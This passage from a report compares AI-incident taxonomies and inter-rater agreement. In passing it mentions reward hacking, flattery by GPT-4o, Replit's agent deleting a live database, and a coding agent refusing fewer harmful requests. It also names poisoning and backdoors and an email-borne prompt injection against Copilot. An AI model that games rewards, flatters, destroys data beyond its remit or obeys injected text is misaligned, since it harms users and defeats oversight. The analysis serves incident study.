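| 250 poisoned documents | None | Poisoning; backdoor | Attack on an AI system |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Reward hacking; scalable oversight | Reward hacking | AI failure |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Reward hacking; side effects | Reward hacking; side effects | AI failure |
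| Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | AI failure |
| Waymo's cars in the power cut | Distributional shift (in part) | Distributional shift; incomplete testing | Failure of human oversight; integration harm |
| Replit's deleted database | Side effects | Side effects | AI failure |
| Insecure-code experiment | None (distributional shift is closest) | None | AI failure |

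The Copilot flaw has no exact match in the 2019 list, which predates the name "prompt injection" by three years. The nearest entry is reprogramming, in which an attacker gives a system a new task by sending it a crafted query, whereas the Copilot attacker sent an email.

The poisoned documents fit both "poisoning" and "backdoor" in the same list, since the first term describes how the attacker got in and the second describes what the model then does. The choice between them matters to a lawyer because the 2019 team classed backdoors, but not poisoning, as a breach of the rules of access. They did so because they pictured a backdoor as the work of a supplier the customer had trusted to train the model.

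The term "distributional shift" only partly describes Waymo's failure that evening, because it leaves out the shortage of staff. Hoffmann's mechanisms describe the failure better. The Chicago gunshot detector caused a similar problem by creating more work than the people supporting it could handle.

The insecure-code model is harder to classify. Amodei and colleagues define distributional shift for a system whose objective is correct, but this model learned from bad examples. Its failure would count as "poisoning" on the 2019 list if an attacker had slipped the flawed code into the training data. Because researchers chose the data themselves, no category on that list fits, though the model would behave the same way in either case.

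"AI failure" covers five of the eight cases and was also the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's random sample, with 89 of 200 incidents. A category this broad gives an engineer little help, because the failures in it need different fixes. OpenAI needed a test for flattery, and Replit needed to keep its agent away from live data.

No column has an entry for self-modification. Amodei and colleagues come close with a robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision. They call this reward hacking, a label that also fits the missing markers of the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the coding agent that refused far fewer harmful requests after reading notes on its own ordinary repairs was not exploiting any score, so the label does not fit its behaviour. Wang, Zhu and colleagues have a category for behaviour that drifts over repeated use. One of their examples is a vending business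 run by Claude. Over three weeks, people talked Claude into giving away goods and setting prices to zero, until the business went broke. "Drift" correctly describes the coding agent's behaviour, but it gives an operator no reason to look for the cause in the agent's notes. Microsoft discusses memory mainly as something an attacker can poison.

The three catalogues also leave out failures that arise between agents, which Manheim's 2019 list at least partly covers.

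### What a good taxonomy needs

Ideally, the categories of a taxonomy cover the whole field, mean the same thing to different people, suggest a remedy and do not overlap. Catalogues of AI failures rarely meet all four conditions, some of which conflict.

Scott and Yampolskiy call a scheme in which one case can carry several labels a "system of descriptors", and reserve "taxonomy" for stricter schemes. By that standard, Hoffmann's scheme and the one from Wang's team are both systems of descriptors. So are the four classes of attack, self-modification, gaming and unmodelled influence, since a thief's notice that ends up in a delivery robot's address book belongs to two of them. Assigning each incident to a single category would let readers add up the counts, but the robot's operator would learn only one of the two classes that apply.

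To test their coverage, Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If the same rate holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 incidents. But all 23 fitted one of the 12 existing modes, so the modes seem to cover publicly reported failures better than the collection does. A catalogue also needs a rule for what to leave out. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects that one of the databases lists smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, even though no AI application caused it.

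Kumar and O'Brien's team deliberately prescribed no remedies, because defences depend on the situation. They instead linked each failure to a separate guide for engineers, and they report that Microsoft changed its development process company-wide as a result. Hoffmann discusses measures for each mechanism. For example, impact assessments might have warned of integration harm, while better security would not have.

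### How far classifiers agree

Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into the four classes plus a fifth group for everything else, and they agree on 70. Some of this agreement is luck. If each of them puts 60 per cent of the incidents into one group and 10 per cent into each of the others, they would agree by chance on 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40 of the incidents. Cohen's kappa removes this share:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.5

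A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If the two people had spread the incidents evenly over the five groups, chance agreement would be only 0.20, and the same 70 matches would give a kappa of 0.625. A catalogue with one dominant category, such as "AI failure", therefore makes raw agreement look better than it is. The precision of kappa also depends on the number of incidents. With 100 incidents, a kappa of 0.5 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.65.

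Wang, Zhu and colleagues report some of the best evidence on agreement between coders. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents, and kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the failure modes and was 0.95 for whether the agent had worked with low or high autonomy. These values are high, but the two researchers had refined the definitions together in more than sixteen rounds. Other people working only from the printed definitions might agree less.

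Results from smaller checks are harder to rely on. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.00, for sorting 31 breakdowns of AI services into four root causes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a perfect kappa of 1.00, but on only 20 incidents. Two people who disagree about 14 per cent of incidents in the long run would have a one in twenty chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. Their true kappa would be about 0.82, given the chance agreement of 0.21 that the paper reports. The second labeller was also not a complete outsider, since the paper cites that person's work.

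When incidents can carry several tags, researchers sometimes measure agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of tags two people both used divided by the number of distinct tags either used. For a taxonomy of AI security incidents, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports a mean of 0.71 among three people who tagged five incidents. They disagreed most about the harm. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was lower, at about 0.55.

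The Agent Incident Registry does not report how often its reviewers agreed on labels. A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so agreement would have proved little. The registry instead flags 113 records in which the agent's role is debatable.

Incidents are often hard to classify because the evidence is incomplete. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) introduced a scheme for recording the technical causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database. Expert annotators found an average of 3.78 technical causes in each of the first 41 incidents, but they could mark only about half of their labels as known and the rest as potential. Two people might therefore agree on what every category means and still classify an incident differently, because press reports lack details of what went wrong inside the system. Annotation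 has also been slow. By 2024, annotators had applied the scheme to 188 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The database held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the database's classifications as underused.

Expert rankings of failures also differ from rankings based on recorded incidents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks the risks of language models by expert opinion. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared this ranking with one based on incidents and found agreement, measured by weighted kappa, of 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth by incidents. They ranked misinformation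 thirteenth, but it came second by incidents. The experts are not necessarily wrong, because anyone can notice a false answer, whereas a successful data theft may never reach the press.

### Organisations and users

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested three of Amodei's five problems against real accidents and found that the technical labels missed much of what had gone wrong. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could have reviewed their drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

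Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patients' records, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe conclude that some jobs may not suit machine learning at all, a possibility that a list of technical problems does not include.

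Amodei and colleagues were choosing problems ready for experiments, which partly answers the criticism. A laboratory can test a penalty on side effects more easily than a company's culture. An organisational category could also become too broad to be useful. "Inadequate safety culture" might describe OpenAI, Replit and Waymo without identifying what any of them should repair. Still, Waymo's case supports the criticism, because a purely technical label leaves out the queue. Recording the organisation's part alongside the mechanism would meet the criticism.

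### Knowing who meant what

A catalogue that sorts by intention requires facts that outsiders often lack. In 48 of the 200 incidents Hoffmann sampled, the harm was deliberate, but nobody could tell whether the developer had built the system to cause it or a user had misused the system. Negligence is also hard to classify. Starbucks used scheduling software that gave its workers erratic hours. Scott and Yampolskiy coded this as negligent and trivially preventable, though they concede that such judgements are partly subjective. Hoffmann counts the same case as unintentional, and assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise.

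Hoffmann keeps the distinction because it identifies who has to act. A rule against building harmful systems will not stop someone from misusing a harmless one. For attacks, the Agent Incident Registry uses an easier test. It defines a safety failure as one in which no adversary supplied the trigger, so its compilers need to know what set the system off but not why anyone did it. Even the trigger may be unclear at first. Anyone filing the Hugging Face intrusion in the week it was disclosed would have had to guess whether a person had sent the agents. The registry allows "unknown" as an answer, which is better than a guess that later readers mistake for a finding.

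### How quickly the lists age

Microsoft revised its taxonomy for agents after 14 months, partly because agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products. The 2019 team expected to need revisions and called its list a "living document".

Broader categories last longer. The accident problems of 2016 still describe most of the cases from 2025 and 2026 that involved no attacker. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found all 12 of their failure modes at both low and high autonomy, and they expect the same 12 modes to take different forms as agents do more on their own. Broad categories give testers less to work with, though. A red team can work out from "visual attacks" that it should try hiding text on a screen, but "attack on an AI system", which will probably never go out of date, is too broad to help it choose a test.

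Revising a list also makes old and new counts hard to compare, because an incident filed under "prompt injection" one year may be filed under "goal hijacking" the next. The Agent Incident Registry reduces this problem by giving each event a permanent number that is independent of its labels. When the categories change, its compilers can relabel the old records.
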